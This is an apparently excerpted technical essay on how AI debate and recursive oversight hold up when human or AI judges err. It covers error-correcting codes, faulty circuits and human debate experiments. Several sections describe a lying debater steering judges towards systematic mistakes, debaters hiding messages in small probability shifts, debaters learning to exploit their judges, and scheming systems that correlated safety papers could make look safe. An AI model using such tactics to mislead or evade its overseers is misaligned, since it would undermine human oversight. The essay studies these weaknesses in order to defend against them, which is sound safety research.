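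The table below compares five-level arguments that use the same rule at every level. The last column gives the smallest number of wrong leaf verdicts that can reverse a true conclusion.

| Rule and true sub-claims | Leaves | ρ | ρ⁵ | Wrong verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of 4, all true | 1,024 | 4 | 1,024 | 1 |
| One decisive sub-claim out of 99 | 9.5 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | 9.5 billion | 50 | 312.5 million | 1 |
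| Majority of 99, 66 true | 9.5 billion | 3.9 | 880 | 1.4 million |
| Majority of 99, all true | 9.5 billion | 1.98 | 30 | 312.5 million |

The first row is the original contract argument. It passes a sensitivity limit of 4, so the protocol allows narrow conjunctions. Bob's random search is then no better than checking random clauses, and one wrong verdict is still enough to reverse the conclusion.

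The 1.4 million wrong verdicts in the fourth row are only 0.015 per cent of the leaves. Each level multiplies the necessary fraction by 17/99, so an argument of this kind loses more than four fifths of its relative distance with every level, while a good code can keep its relative distance constant as it grows.

### When the human at the leaf is wrong

The theorem of Li and colleagues holds no matter how many false sub-claims Alice makes but, like the earlier theorems, it assumes that the human oracle's answers are correct. The effect of a wrong answer at a leaf depends on whether Alice is lying.

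Suppose Alice is lying and Bob reaches a false leaf, but the human wrongly agrees with her. If this happens at random 5 per cent of the time, the chance of catching her in one run falls only slightly, from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 1,080. But Alice chooses the sub-claims, so she can try to build an argument whose false leaves are all ones that people get wrong. She needs one such leaf in the contract, but about 1.4 million in the tree with 66 true sub-claims out of 99. If she finds them, she wins every run, so repeating the debate does not help.

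An honest Alice loses a run if the human wrongly rejects a true leaf. The parties run the debate 4,700 times to catch a lie, and a single loss counts as proof that Alice lied. For an honest Alice to have a 99 per cent chance of winning every run, people can misjudge only about one in 470,000 of the leaves that Bob reaches.

Counting Alice's losses instead of rejecting her after the first one relaxes this requirement. An honest Alice loses at the human error rate, while a liar might lose only once in 1,024 runs, so the error rate must be well below 0.1 per cent to tell them apart. At an error rate of 0.05 per cent, distinguishing an honest Alice from a liar with a 1 per cent chance of error either way takes roughly 70,000 runs, assuming that people judge the false leaves correctly. If people are wrong 1 per cent of the time, an honest Alice may lose ten times as often as a liar.

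Alice can avoid these losses by predicting human mistakes and giving the answers people will give. The conclusion stays correct as long as the mistakes do not add up to a sensitive block, but they reduce the margin. Suppose 66 of 99 leaf questions under a claim have the true answer "yes", and people wrongly say "no" to one of them. Alice now lists 65, and 16 more changes would overturn the majority, so ρ rises to 65/16, or 4.06. Under a limit of 4, Bob can reject her argument because of that one mistake. Raising the limit to 5 allows four such mistakes under the claim, but lowers the chance of catching a liar over five levels from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 3,125.

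## Adding redundancy to an argument that has none

Prover-estimator debate and the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues work only for arguments that are already fairly insensitive to mistakes. UK AISI expects most practical arguments to have at least one step on which the whole argument depends. For example, the debaters may first explain what a question means and then present several pieces of evidence. If they misstate the question, the evidence won't help. In the contract, such a step might be the definition of "material breach". To protect that step, a designer has to collect more answers about it.

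### Where to get extra answers

| Source | Cost | Mistakes it reduces | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking one lawyer again | One answer each time | Slips | Whatever the lawyer remembers or firmly believes |
| A panel | One answer per member | Mistakes peculiar to one lawyer | Mistakes that most lawyers share |
| Rewording | One answer per wording, plus a check that the wordings mean the same | Mistakes caused by wording | Misunderstandings of the subject |
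| Separate lines of evidence | A new sub-argument for each line | Mistakes confined to one line | Mistakes in anything the lines share |

Separate lines of evidence take the most work, but they can correct a mistake of substance that most lawyers make. Suppose M uses the majority of three lines to decide whether the supplier can leave without notice, and each line is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the lines fail independently, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. But suppose lawyers misread the definition of "material breach" in 5 per cent of contracts, which makes all three lines wrong. If each line is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, the majority is now wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and adding more lines can't bring that below 5 per cent. The designer would do better to use the extra answers on the definition.

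The panel's error rate also depends on where in the argument it votes. MacIver (2019) discusses a conclusion that holds only if two premises are both true. If each lawyer judges each premise correctly 65 per cent of the time, independently, only 42 per cent of lawyers accept the conclusion when it is true. When 101 lawyers vote on the conclusion, the majority is then wrong about 94 per cent of the time. When they vote on each premise and software combines the results, the error is below 1 per cent. The same reversal happens whenever accuracy on each premise is between 50 and about 71 per cent. In a recursive argument, people should therefore vote on the leaf questions, before individual mistakes combine.

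### Judges who make the same mistakes

Five judges who each err 10 per cent of the time, independently, give a wrong majority 0.9 per cent of the time. Larger panels help much less if their members tend to err together. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's error, and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The total for n judges has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so the variance of the panel's average is

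(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r).

An independent panel of m judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective size of the correlated panel:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 25 judges and a correlation of 0.2, m is 25/5.8, or about 4.3. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only five independent judges.

This formula describes how much the average varies, but how often the majority is wrong depends on how the judges come to share errors. In one simple model, each question's error rate is drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 10 per cent, and judges err independently at that rate. With a correlation of 0.2, a majority of 25 judges is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about once in six million with no correlation. An unlimited panel would still be wrong 2.3 per cent of the time, because that share of the questions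 has an error rate above one half. In this model, correlation between judges is the same thing as systematic error on some questions, and a debater who knows which questions these are can steer the argument towards one.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed an early remedy for recursive oversight called *reliability amplification*. If an agent makes a harmful decision 1 per cent of the time, a larger system that relies on ten such decisions is harmful nearly 10 per cent of the time. Training a new agent to imitate that system and repeating the process would soon make failure almost certain. Christiano suggested reducing the risk again after each round:

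1. Draw three agents, each with a small probability ε of being adversarial.
2. Let them discuss the decision and each propose an action.
3. Let each agent vote for every proposal it approves of, and choose at random among those with the most votes.

If ε is 1 per cent, two or more of the three agents are adversarial only 0.03 per cent of the time. Exactly one is adversarial 2.9 per cent of the time, and the other two have to recognise its proposal as bad. If they can't, the bad proposal wins a third of the time, and the overall risk is still about 1 per cent. If they let it through one time in ten, the risk falls to about 0.3 per cent.

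Even if the sound agents always recognise a bad proposal, the method works only when ε is small enough. A round that combines ten decisions and then uses three copies of the result changes ε to about 3(10ε)², or 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/300. A risk of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent, but a risk of 1 per cent rises to about 3 per cent.

Christiano pointed out several differences from ordinary redundant computing, where all working copies give the same answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, agents that pick at random and cannot agree on a good answer cannot reduce the risk of choosing the bad one below 1 per cent. With long plans, choosing one agent's first step can commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands. An adversarial agent much more capable than the others could also sway the discussion.

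The method also assumes a failure comes from the particular agent, not the question. Christiano treated questions that mislead most agents as a separate problem, *security amplification*.

### Circuits with faulty gates

The requirement that ε be small enough has a much older counterpart in computing. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied how to build a reliable machine from parts that fail at random. The basic part is a majority gate, which outputs the value of at least two of its three inputs but gives the opposite value with probability ε. If the inputs should all be the same and each is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

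η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is below 1/6, repeating this step moves any error rate that starts below one half to a stable level, which is roughly ε + 3ε² for small ε. If gates fail 8 per cent of the time, for example, the error rate settles at about 11 per cent. When ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss.

A useful machine also has to combine inputs that carry different information. The upper bound on the error rate is then ε + 3η, which grows with every step. Von Neumann therefore built three copies of each stage and took majorities of their outputs before the next stage. This construction works if gates fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. If they fail 0.41 per cent of the time, the final error rate is 2 per cent. But every extra level roughly triples the size of the machine, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

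A second design, *multiplexing*, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same value. A computing layer can double the share of wrong wires, say from 5 to 10 per cent, and a restoring layer of majority gates then reduces it to about 2.8 per cent. The designer has to shuffle the wires before the restoring layer, because otherwise a gate's three inputs may all be copies of the same wire and have the same error.

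Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas, which are circuits shaped like trees, when each gate has three inputs. They extended the result to gates with any odd number k of inputs. The limit is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This gives 23 per cent for five inputs and 30 per cent for nine.

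In amplification, a person combines the answers at each step, so the combining steps behave like faulty gates. In a debate, software can apply the agreed rule almost perfectly, so mistakes come almost entirely from the human judgments at the leaves. If those mistakes are independent and each judgment is wrong less than half the time, taking a majority of several judgments reduces the error rate. Von Neumann called a constant, independent error rate unrealistic, because a part's reliability may depend on its inputs and history and may differ between parts. The reliability of human judges can vary in the same ways.

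### Majority trees and an adversary

In a ten-level tree of three-way majorities, an adversary can reverse the root by making 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 59,049 leaves wrong, or 1.7 per cent. If errors are instead independent and each leaf has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong root is below 1 in 10³⁴.

The table below shows what happens when a designer arranges 59,049 answers to the same question in fewer levels.

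| Levels | Inputs to each majority | Wrong leaves needed | Share of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 9 | 3,125 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 243 | 14,884 | 25% |
| 1 | 59,049 | 29,525 | Just over 50% |

To win a single majority vote, an adversary needs more than half of all the answers to be wrong. In a tree of votes, fewer wrong answers are enough, because the adversary can win each necessary group by one vote and ignore the others. A designer should therefore put all the answers to one question into one vote. An argument that combines different claims needs several levels of voting, and the designer can only keep the number of levels small. If the argument has many separate questions, the adversary can still concentrate on the panel for one of them, which is the weakness of the repetition code.

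### Asking again only when in doubt

When errors are independent, the judge can use many fewer answers by deciding after each one whether to ask again. Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal introduced a model of this in 1994, in which the judge may repeat questions and each answer is independently wrong with a fixed probability below one half. Gu, Li and Xu (2026) explain in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* that a procedure needing R correct answers can always work with about R log R noisy ones, by repeating each question about log R times and taking the majority answer.

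Some questions don't need the extra logarithmic factor. Suppose lawyers misjudge each of the 1,024 clauses 10 per cent of the time, independently. Asking a panel of 19 lawyers about each clause takes 19,456 answers and leaves a 0.4 per cent chance that at least one panel is wrong. Instead, the judge could keep asking lawyers about a clause until the "acceptable" answers lead by two or the "unacceptable" answers lead by six. A sound clause then takes 2.5 answers on average, and a sound contract about 2,560. The judge wrongly rejects a sound contract 0.2 per cent of the time, and misses the bad clause in a contract that has just one 1.2 per cent of the time.

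This works because a sound clause rarely produces a long run of false alarms, and one bad clause is enough to reject the contract. If M computed whether the number of acceptable clauses was odd, the judge would have to be right about every clause, and the extra factor would be unavoidable. Gu and colleagues proved a general lower bound of order I log I, where I is the *total influence*, the number of single answers whose reversal would change the result, averaged over all possible lists of answers. I is 1,024 for the odd-or-even question, but it is almost zero for the original contract argument because most lists contain many "no" answers.

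Constant factors also matter when people have to supply the answers. *Noisy Computing of the Threshold Function* (2024) considers a case where a third of the answers are wrong and M has to tell whether the correct answer is "yes" for at least n^(1/3) of n questions. The minimum number of answers M needs is about 2.5 n log n, whereas the 1994 bounds only placed it between 0.05 and 434 times n log n.

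These savings depend on each repetition having a fresh chance of producing the correct answer. If most lawyers misjudge the clause, the wrong answer will soon gain the required lead.

### Coding a whole conversation

When later questions depend on earlier answers, one early mistake can make the rest of a conversation useless. In the early 1990s, Schulman studied how two parties can hold a conversation when an adversary corrupts some of their transmissions. Encoding each message separately isn't enough, because in a conversation of 1,000 equally long messages, an adversary can replace one message by corrupting 0.1 per cent of the symbols, and everything that follows may depend on that message.

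Schulman used *tree codes*, in which each transmitted symbol depends on everything the sender has sent so far. From the point where two histories first differ, their encodings must differ in at least a fixed fraction of positions, so evidence of an early misunderstanding keeps accumulating. Schulman proved that such codes exist with a fixed alphabet, but earlier efficient constructions either weakened one of the guarantees or relied on a conjecture. *Explicit O(1) Tree Code* (Dittmer and Ostrovsky, 2026) removes both limitations, and its encoder takes a number of steps proportional to the number of input bits.

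Schulman's first scheme tolerated corruption of 1/240 of the transmitted bits. Braverman and Rao used a larger alphabet to raise the limit to 1/4, which is optimal because one party sends at most half of the symbols, and an adversary who corrupts half of those can make two different inputs look equally likely. Random errors are easier to handle, since Schulman's method can tolerate any random error rate below one half by repeating symbols (*Bridging the Capacity Gap Between Interactive and One-Way Communication*, 2016).

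When a conversation is sent in bits, no scheme can tolerate corruption of more than 1/6 of them. Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Interactive Coding Achieving Optimal Error Resilience Over the Binary Channel*, reached this limit with an efficient scheme whose length is proportional to the original conversation's. The scheme builds on an earlier method in which Alice sends her current guess and Bob replies with one of four instructions: add 0, add 1, delete the last bit, or confirm. The instructions are encoded as 000, 011, 101 and 110, which differ from one another in two thirds of their positions, so an adversary has to corrupt at least a third of Bob's bits to mislead Alice. Bob sends half of all the bits, so this is 1/6 of the total.

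Software already carries messages between debaters reliably, so those messages hardly need this protection. But people could use similar instructions when M asks a chain of questions. At each step, lawyers would see the answers so far and either answer the next question or send M back one step. At the end of the chain, each further reply would add or remove a confirmation, and M would go back only when no confirmations were left.

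A correct reply moves M one step towards the right conclusion, and a wrong one moves it at most one step away. With ten questions in the chain and 100 replies in total, M reaches the right conclusion despite up to 45 wrong replies, even if an adversary chooses which replies are wrong. This corrects occasional mistakes, including early ones, but if lawyers persistently misjudge which country's law governs the contract, they will repeat the mistake every time M returns to that question.

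### Formulas that resist adversarial faults

In von Neumann's model, the last gate may fail however well the others work, so no circuit can guarantee a correct output more often than a single gate can. *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits* (2018) gives this as the reason Kleitman, Leighton and Ma turned to a milder kind of fault, the *short circuit*. A short-circuited gate passes on one of its inputs instead of combining them, so its output is still correct when its inputs agree. But an adversary may choose which gates fail and which input each passes on. A person who should weigh two considerations but attends to only one makes a similar mistake.

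*Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Kalai, Lewko and Rao) showed how to convert any formula into one that tolerates short-circuit errors in almost 1/10 of the gates on every path from an input to the output. *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (Braverman, Efremenko et al., 2018) credits that paper with a limit of 1/6 and raises it to 1/5. It also proves that for some formulas, tolerating a full 1/5 would require an exponential increase in size. *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler et al., 2022) extended the method to general circuits, where one gate's output can feed several others, and reached a limit of 1/51.

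The conversion first turns the formula into a conversation between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice holds an input x for which the formula gives 0, and Bob holds an input y for which it gives 1. They start at the output gate and move down. At an AND gate, Alice names a branch that is 0 on x, and at an OR gate, Bob names a branch that is 1 on y. They finish at an input bit where x and y differ. The designer protects this conversation with an interactive code and then turns it back into a formula, which is larger but more robust than the original.

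The first half of this method closely resembles a debate, where the debater who denies a conjunction names the false branch. The new formula computes the same function of the same answers, so if one wrong human answer changes the original formula's result, it also changes the new one's. Restructuring M can therefore correct mistakes in combining answers, but correcting the answers themselves requires asking more questions.

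| Theory | Fault | Who places it | Limit | Closest human mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gates | A gate reverses its output | Chance | Below 1/6, for formulas with three-input gates | A slip in combining sub-claims |
| Noisy answers | An answer is reversed | Chance, afresh each time | Below 1/2 | A slip in answering |
| Interactive coding | A transmitted symbol changes | An adversary | Below 1/4 of symbols, or 1/6 of bits | Misreading a message |
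| Short circuits | A gate passes on one input | An adversary | Below 1/5 of gates on each path | Ignoring one of two considerations |

### Combining correlated evidence

Von Neumann's construction is an example of a *threshold theorem*, which shows how to make a computation reliable as long as its parts fail rarely enough. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether similar theorems could turn unstable natural-language arguments into stable ones. Applying the construction directly to arguments would not work, because three copies of an argument contain the same mistakes. The designer would need three different arguments for the same claim, and some assurance that they don't share a hidden weakness.

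UK AISI therefore also asks how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, on which topics independence is likely, and whether debate itself could settle such questions. Using debate for this is risky if the bias that links the evidence also affects the people judging its independence. Another of UK AISI's open problems is based on the intuition that accidental mistakes at a critical step do less harm than strategic ones. If this were proved, designers might need less redundancy where debaters can't choose the mistake.

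*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing oversight methods, including debate and recursive reward modelling, have no good way to combine correlated evidence. It considers a plan in which AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The agents may share training data, their papers may share assumptions and methods, and the human reviewers may share biases. Even if the uncertainty reported in each paper is correct, treating the papers as independent could make a dangerous system look safe. Measuring correlations between pairs of papers is not enough, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated.

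A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten papers all report that a new system is safe. A safe system would always produce such results, and a scheming one would produce each of them half the time. If the papers are independent, the evidence favours safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Starting from even odds, the probability of scheming falls to 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten papers rely on a false assumption, in which case a scheming system would also pass every test. The probability that it passes all ten is

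0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

The evidence now favours safety by only about 10 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 9 per cent. An eleventh paper of the same kind would barely change either figure. A separate study that reduced the chance of a false assumption to 1 per cent would raise the ratio to about 91 to 1.

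## How often human judges err, and what their errors do in training

Most calculations so far have assumed that people err 1 to 10 per cent of the time. In recent experiments, people were wrong about a quarter to a half of the time, even with AI help. Researchers pick questions that their judges can't easily answer alone, so these figures are probably higher than the error rate on well-chosen leaf questions. The experiments show how research, debate, voting and persuasion affect human mistakes, but they don't give a value for ε, the share of wrong answers that Irving's assumption allows.

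### Confirmation bias in assisted evaluation

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 turns on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and accuracy was highest among those who exchanged none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But participants may also have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, which would be a less encouraging explanation for part of the 2022 result.

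That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of the questions and accepts the model's answers on the rest, of which 75 per cent are right. Together they are right 30 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5 per cent of the time, but the person has caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer themselves.

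For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time. About half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants were right 74 per cent of the time without the list and 73 per cent with it. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

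The online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but many treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as confirmation. One participant who found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39 per cent of the research questions it suggested would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

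In a smaller experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, participants were right 69 per cent of the time after chatting with the model, and 73 per cent if they also read one argument for each side. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds.

### Human judges in debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier debate experiments, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. In 2024, debates between strong language models helped weaker model judges under similar conditions. Another 2024 study found that, without a hidden text, debate had no consistent benefit over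 letting model judges answer directly.

Two newer experiments recorded what judges believed before the debate, which helps separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds and the judge could ask them questions. In another 448 sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time.

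Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five conditions, about 100 in each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and exascale computing, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The vote results come from a reanalysis that combined the verdicts of judges who had read a debate.

| Experiment | Help | Wrong before | Wrong after |
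|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 37% | 30% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 39% | 40% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 59% | 42% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 49% | 51% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate and majority vote | 57% | 38% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate and confidence-weighted vote | 54% | 35% |

Debate reduced mistakes in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. However, the improvement Carro and colleagues found, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent right, may overstate the benefit. The questions had two choices, so judges in the debate condition started out doing worse than chance. If many of them were guessing and had been unlucky at first, their accuracy would have risen towards 50 per cent on a second attempt without any help. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them.

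Ignoring uncertain answers reduces the error rate further, but it would leave most questions undecided. Judges who read a debate on the question they had to answer were wrong 39 per cent of the time. When their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, they were wrong 25 per cent of the time, but they were that confident in only 28 per cent of their answers.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments record whether the judge reached the right verdict but not whether they found the flaw. A lawyer who rejects a bad clause for a mistaken reason counts as correct, but may accept the next clause that has the same problem.

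### Mistakes that recur and mistakes that judges share

If judges erred independently, with the same chance of error on every question, a majority vote among about 30 judges could reduce the 30 per cent error rate in the COVID-19 debates to 1 per cent. Reducing the 42 per cent error rate in the science debates to the same level would take about 230 judges. But many of these mistakes seem to be systematic, so adding judges may not correct them.

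None of these experiments asked people the same question twice without giving them new information in between, so the closest evidence is judges' answers before and after a debate. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, 57 per cent of judges with mainstream views who began with a wrong answer were wrong after the debate, compared with 13 per cent of those who began with a right one. If each answer had the same independent chance of error, both groups would have ended at the overall rate of 29 per cent. Among all judges, debate corrected 62 per cent of the wrong answers given with low confidence but only 33 per cent of those given with high confidence.

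Indirect evidence also suggests that different people fail on the same questions. Recchia and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the log-odds that participants gave to the correct answers. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants, so the variance between questions was more than eight times as large. They do not interpret this as shared error, and the figures do not include the correlation needed to calculate a panel's effective size. Still, the figures suggest that the question matters much more than the judge. One likely reason is that all participants saw the same GPT-4 answers, including the 12 wrong ones. Judges in a debate would also read the same transcript.

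The votes in the study by Carro and colleagues also suggest that judges tend to make the same mistakes. After reading a debate, individual judges were right about 61 per cent of the time and majorities 62.5 per cent. If the judges had erred independently, majorities in groups of three should have been right about 67 per cent of the time, though the sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Discussing the debate afterwards for up to ten minutes didn't help, as groups went from 63 to 62 per cent right.

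One false belief can also cause mistakes on several questions, and Carro and colleagues built their questions around this effect. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to be wrong both about American policy on them in the 1970s and about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. A designer who asked both questions to get two separate lines of evidence would get two mistakes with the same cause.

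Research on courts gives a different picture of how judges vary, although it doesn't involve AI debates. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model to predict each judge's decisions. A few simple conditions explained a substantial part of the judges' behaviour, but a model trained on one judge often predicted another poorly. Two judges disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Asking one of these judges again would probably produce the same decision, while a panel would combine different habits. These decisions have no answer key, so the study measures disagreement rather than error. Judges may differ more on matters of discretion than people do on factual questions where the same evidence misleads everyone.

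*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, also covers experiments in which the way a case was presented changed the decisions of jurors and professional judges, known as a framing effect. This supports having the judge, not a debater, vary the wording of a leaf question. Judges' own previous rulings may also influence them. Studies of asylum and immigration cases found that some judges tended to alternate between decisions, as if several similar rulings in a row made a different one due. A judge who does this violates the theorems' assumption that the judge is a fixed oracle.

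Panels of AI judges can share mistakes too. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, increasing a panel from three to seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not reliably improve its results. When the seven copies discussed a debate, correct judges in the minority switched to the majority view 16.5 per cent of the time, while incorrect ones switched only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, correct judges in the minority switched 11.1 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 27.8 per cent, so discussion favoured the correct answer. Those panels also gave each judge a different persona, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

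### Steering a judge towards a mistake

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges advised by a single, unopposed AI ended up wrong 16 per cent of the time when it defended the right answer and 63 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong one. A wrong adviser persuaded 51 per cent of the judges who had started with the right answer to abandon it.

Judges with mainstream views were much less likely to abandon a right answer when they heard an opposing debater. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of sessions with a single adviser, but in only 9 per cent of debates.

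In both this study and the one by Carro and colleagues, the AI systems argued about questions the researchers gave them. Carro and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about average cases, not about the worst questions a debater could reach. If the debaters chose the claims, the error rate in the COVID-19 debates could be well above the 30 per cent observed.

A debater can also influence a judge by choosing among true statements. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe. She can pick evidence that also suggests the owner neglected its maintenance, which nobody asked about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this for doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice predicts the probability of each step. She shifts every prediction slightly in a direction that depends on a hidden message. If M is K-Lipschitz with K = 1, shifts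 smaller than 1/2,400 have almost no effect on whether she wins, but over several million steps they could reveal a sizeable part of the message. The remedy is to let Bob challenge the average deviation over many steps. With a window of 256 steps, the judge can detect a persistent shift of 1/2,400.

Holland and colleagues study what the judge learns rather than wrong verdicts. But an impression a lawyer forms during one part of a contract debate could affect how they judge a later clause, and checking whether each statement is true on its own would not detect this.

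### Wrong verdicts as a training signal

In training, a wrong verdict rewards the wrong debater, which makes that debater more likely to argue the same way again. Most training experiments use AI judges because millions of human verdicts would be too expensive. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. When the team trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, a model trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge, and training through debate reduced this exploitation. Carro and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

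Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a related failure in models that learn from their own verdicts. When the judge sees a proposed answer without a reference answer, its verdict does not reliably indicate whether the proposed answer is correct. The people who saw GPT-4's answers before doing their research had a similar problem. None of these training results shows how quickly debaters would learn to exploit human judges.

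Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask how much damage a limited number of wrong verdicts can do. They treat debate as *online learning*, in which a learner answers questions one at a time and gets feedback after each. In every round, Alice proposes an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which kinds of judge are possible but not which one they have, and they see only the verdict, never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often Alice's proposed answer is wrong.

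They proved that for every d there is a learning problem with these two properties:

- If the judge always follows the rules, the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes.
- If k verdicts are corrupted, every learner can be made to make a number of mistakes proportional to dk.

To illustrate the problem they constructed, suppose debaters argue in every round about whether a particular contract contains a loophole, and there are 1,000 possible arguments. If the loophole exists, exactly one argument reveals it, and the judge says "loophole" only when a debater uses that argument. If there is no loophole, the judge always says "no loophole".

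The debaters cooperate and try two new arguments per round, so they need 500 rounds to try all 1,000. Until they find the revealing argument, they can't tell which answer is right. If Alice alternates between the two answers, she makes 250 mistakes in those 500 rounds, whichever answer is true. After that she knows the answer and makes no more mistakes, so d is 250 here.

Now suppose an adversary can change ten verdicts. Whenever a debater uses the revealing argument, the adversary changes "loophole" to "no loophole", until it has made all ten changes. To be sure there is no loophole, the debaters have to try every argument 11 times, which takes 5,500 rounds. Alice makes 2,750 mistakes if she alternates, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer. Ten wrong verdicts, or 0.18 per cent of the total, therefore cause 2,500 additional mistakes.

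If the debaters try all the arguments equally often, the revealing one appears in one round out of 500. The adversary can keep Alice guessing indefinitely by changing only the verdicts in those rounds, which are 0.2 per cent of the total. She is then wrong half of the time.

Ordinary online learning is much less fragile because the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, except in the k corrupted rounds. For a problem with a mistake bound of L when every answer is correct, a good learner makes at most

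k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes. With k = 10 and L = 250, that is about 10 + 50 + 250 = 310 if the constant factors are 1. As the number of rounds grows, the learner's error rate approaches the corruption rate. Every uncorrupted round provides evidence about the answer, so the adversary can't hide it by changing a few. In the loophole problem, nearly all verdicts are the same whether or not the loophole exists, and the adversary changes the few that would be different.

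Having more arguments that reveal the truth helps debaters learn from an unreliable judge, just as redundancy in M protects a single verdict. If 100 of the 1,000 arguments revealed the loophole, two arguments chosen at random would include at least one that did 19 per cent of the time. The adversary would use up its ten changes, and the debaters would first see a correct "loophole" verdict after about 58 rounds on average.

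### Beyond the worst case

The adversary in this theorem sees the debaters' arguments before deciding which verdicts to change. Lechner and colleagues give another example in which the wrong verdicts fall in randomly chosen rounds. The right answer is the same for every question, and the judge gives it after three of the four possible exchanges of arguments. Debaters who choose their arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. If the judge also gives the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, the verdict is right only

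2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2

of the time. The verdicts then contain no information, and Alice is wrong in half of the rounds.

A slightly more reliable judge would avoid this. If the additional errors affected a fifth of the rounds instead of a third, the verdict would be right 60 per cent of the time, and the majority would eventually settle on the right answer. Alice's error rate would approach zero even though the judge kept making mistakes. The damage therefore depends on how much information the remaining verdicts contain as well as on the judge's error rate.

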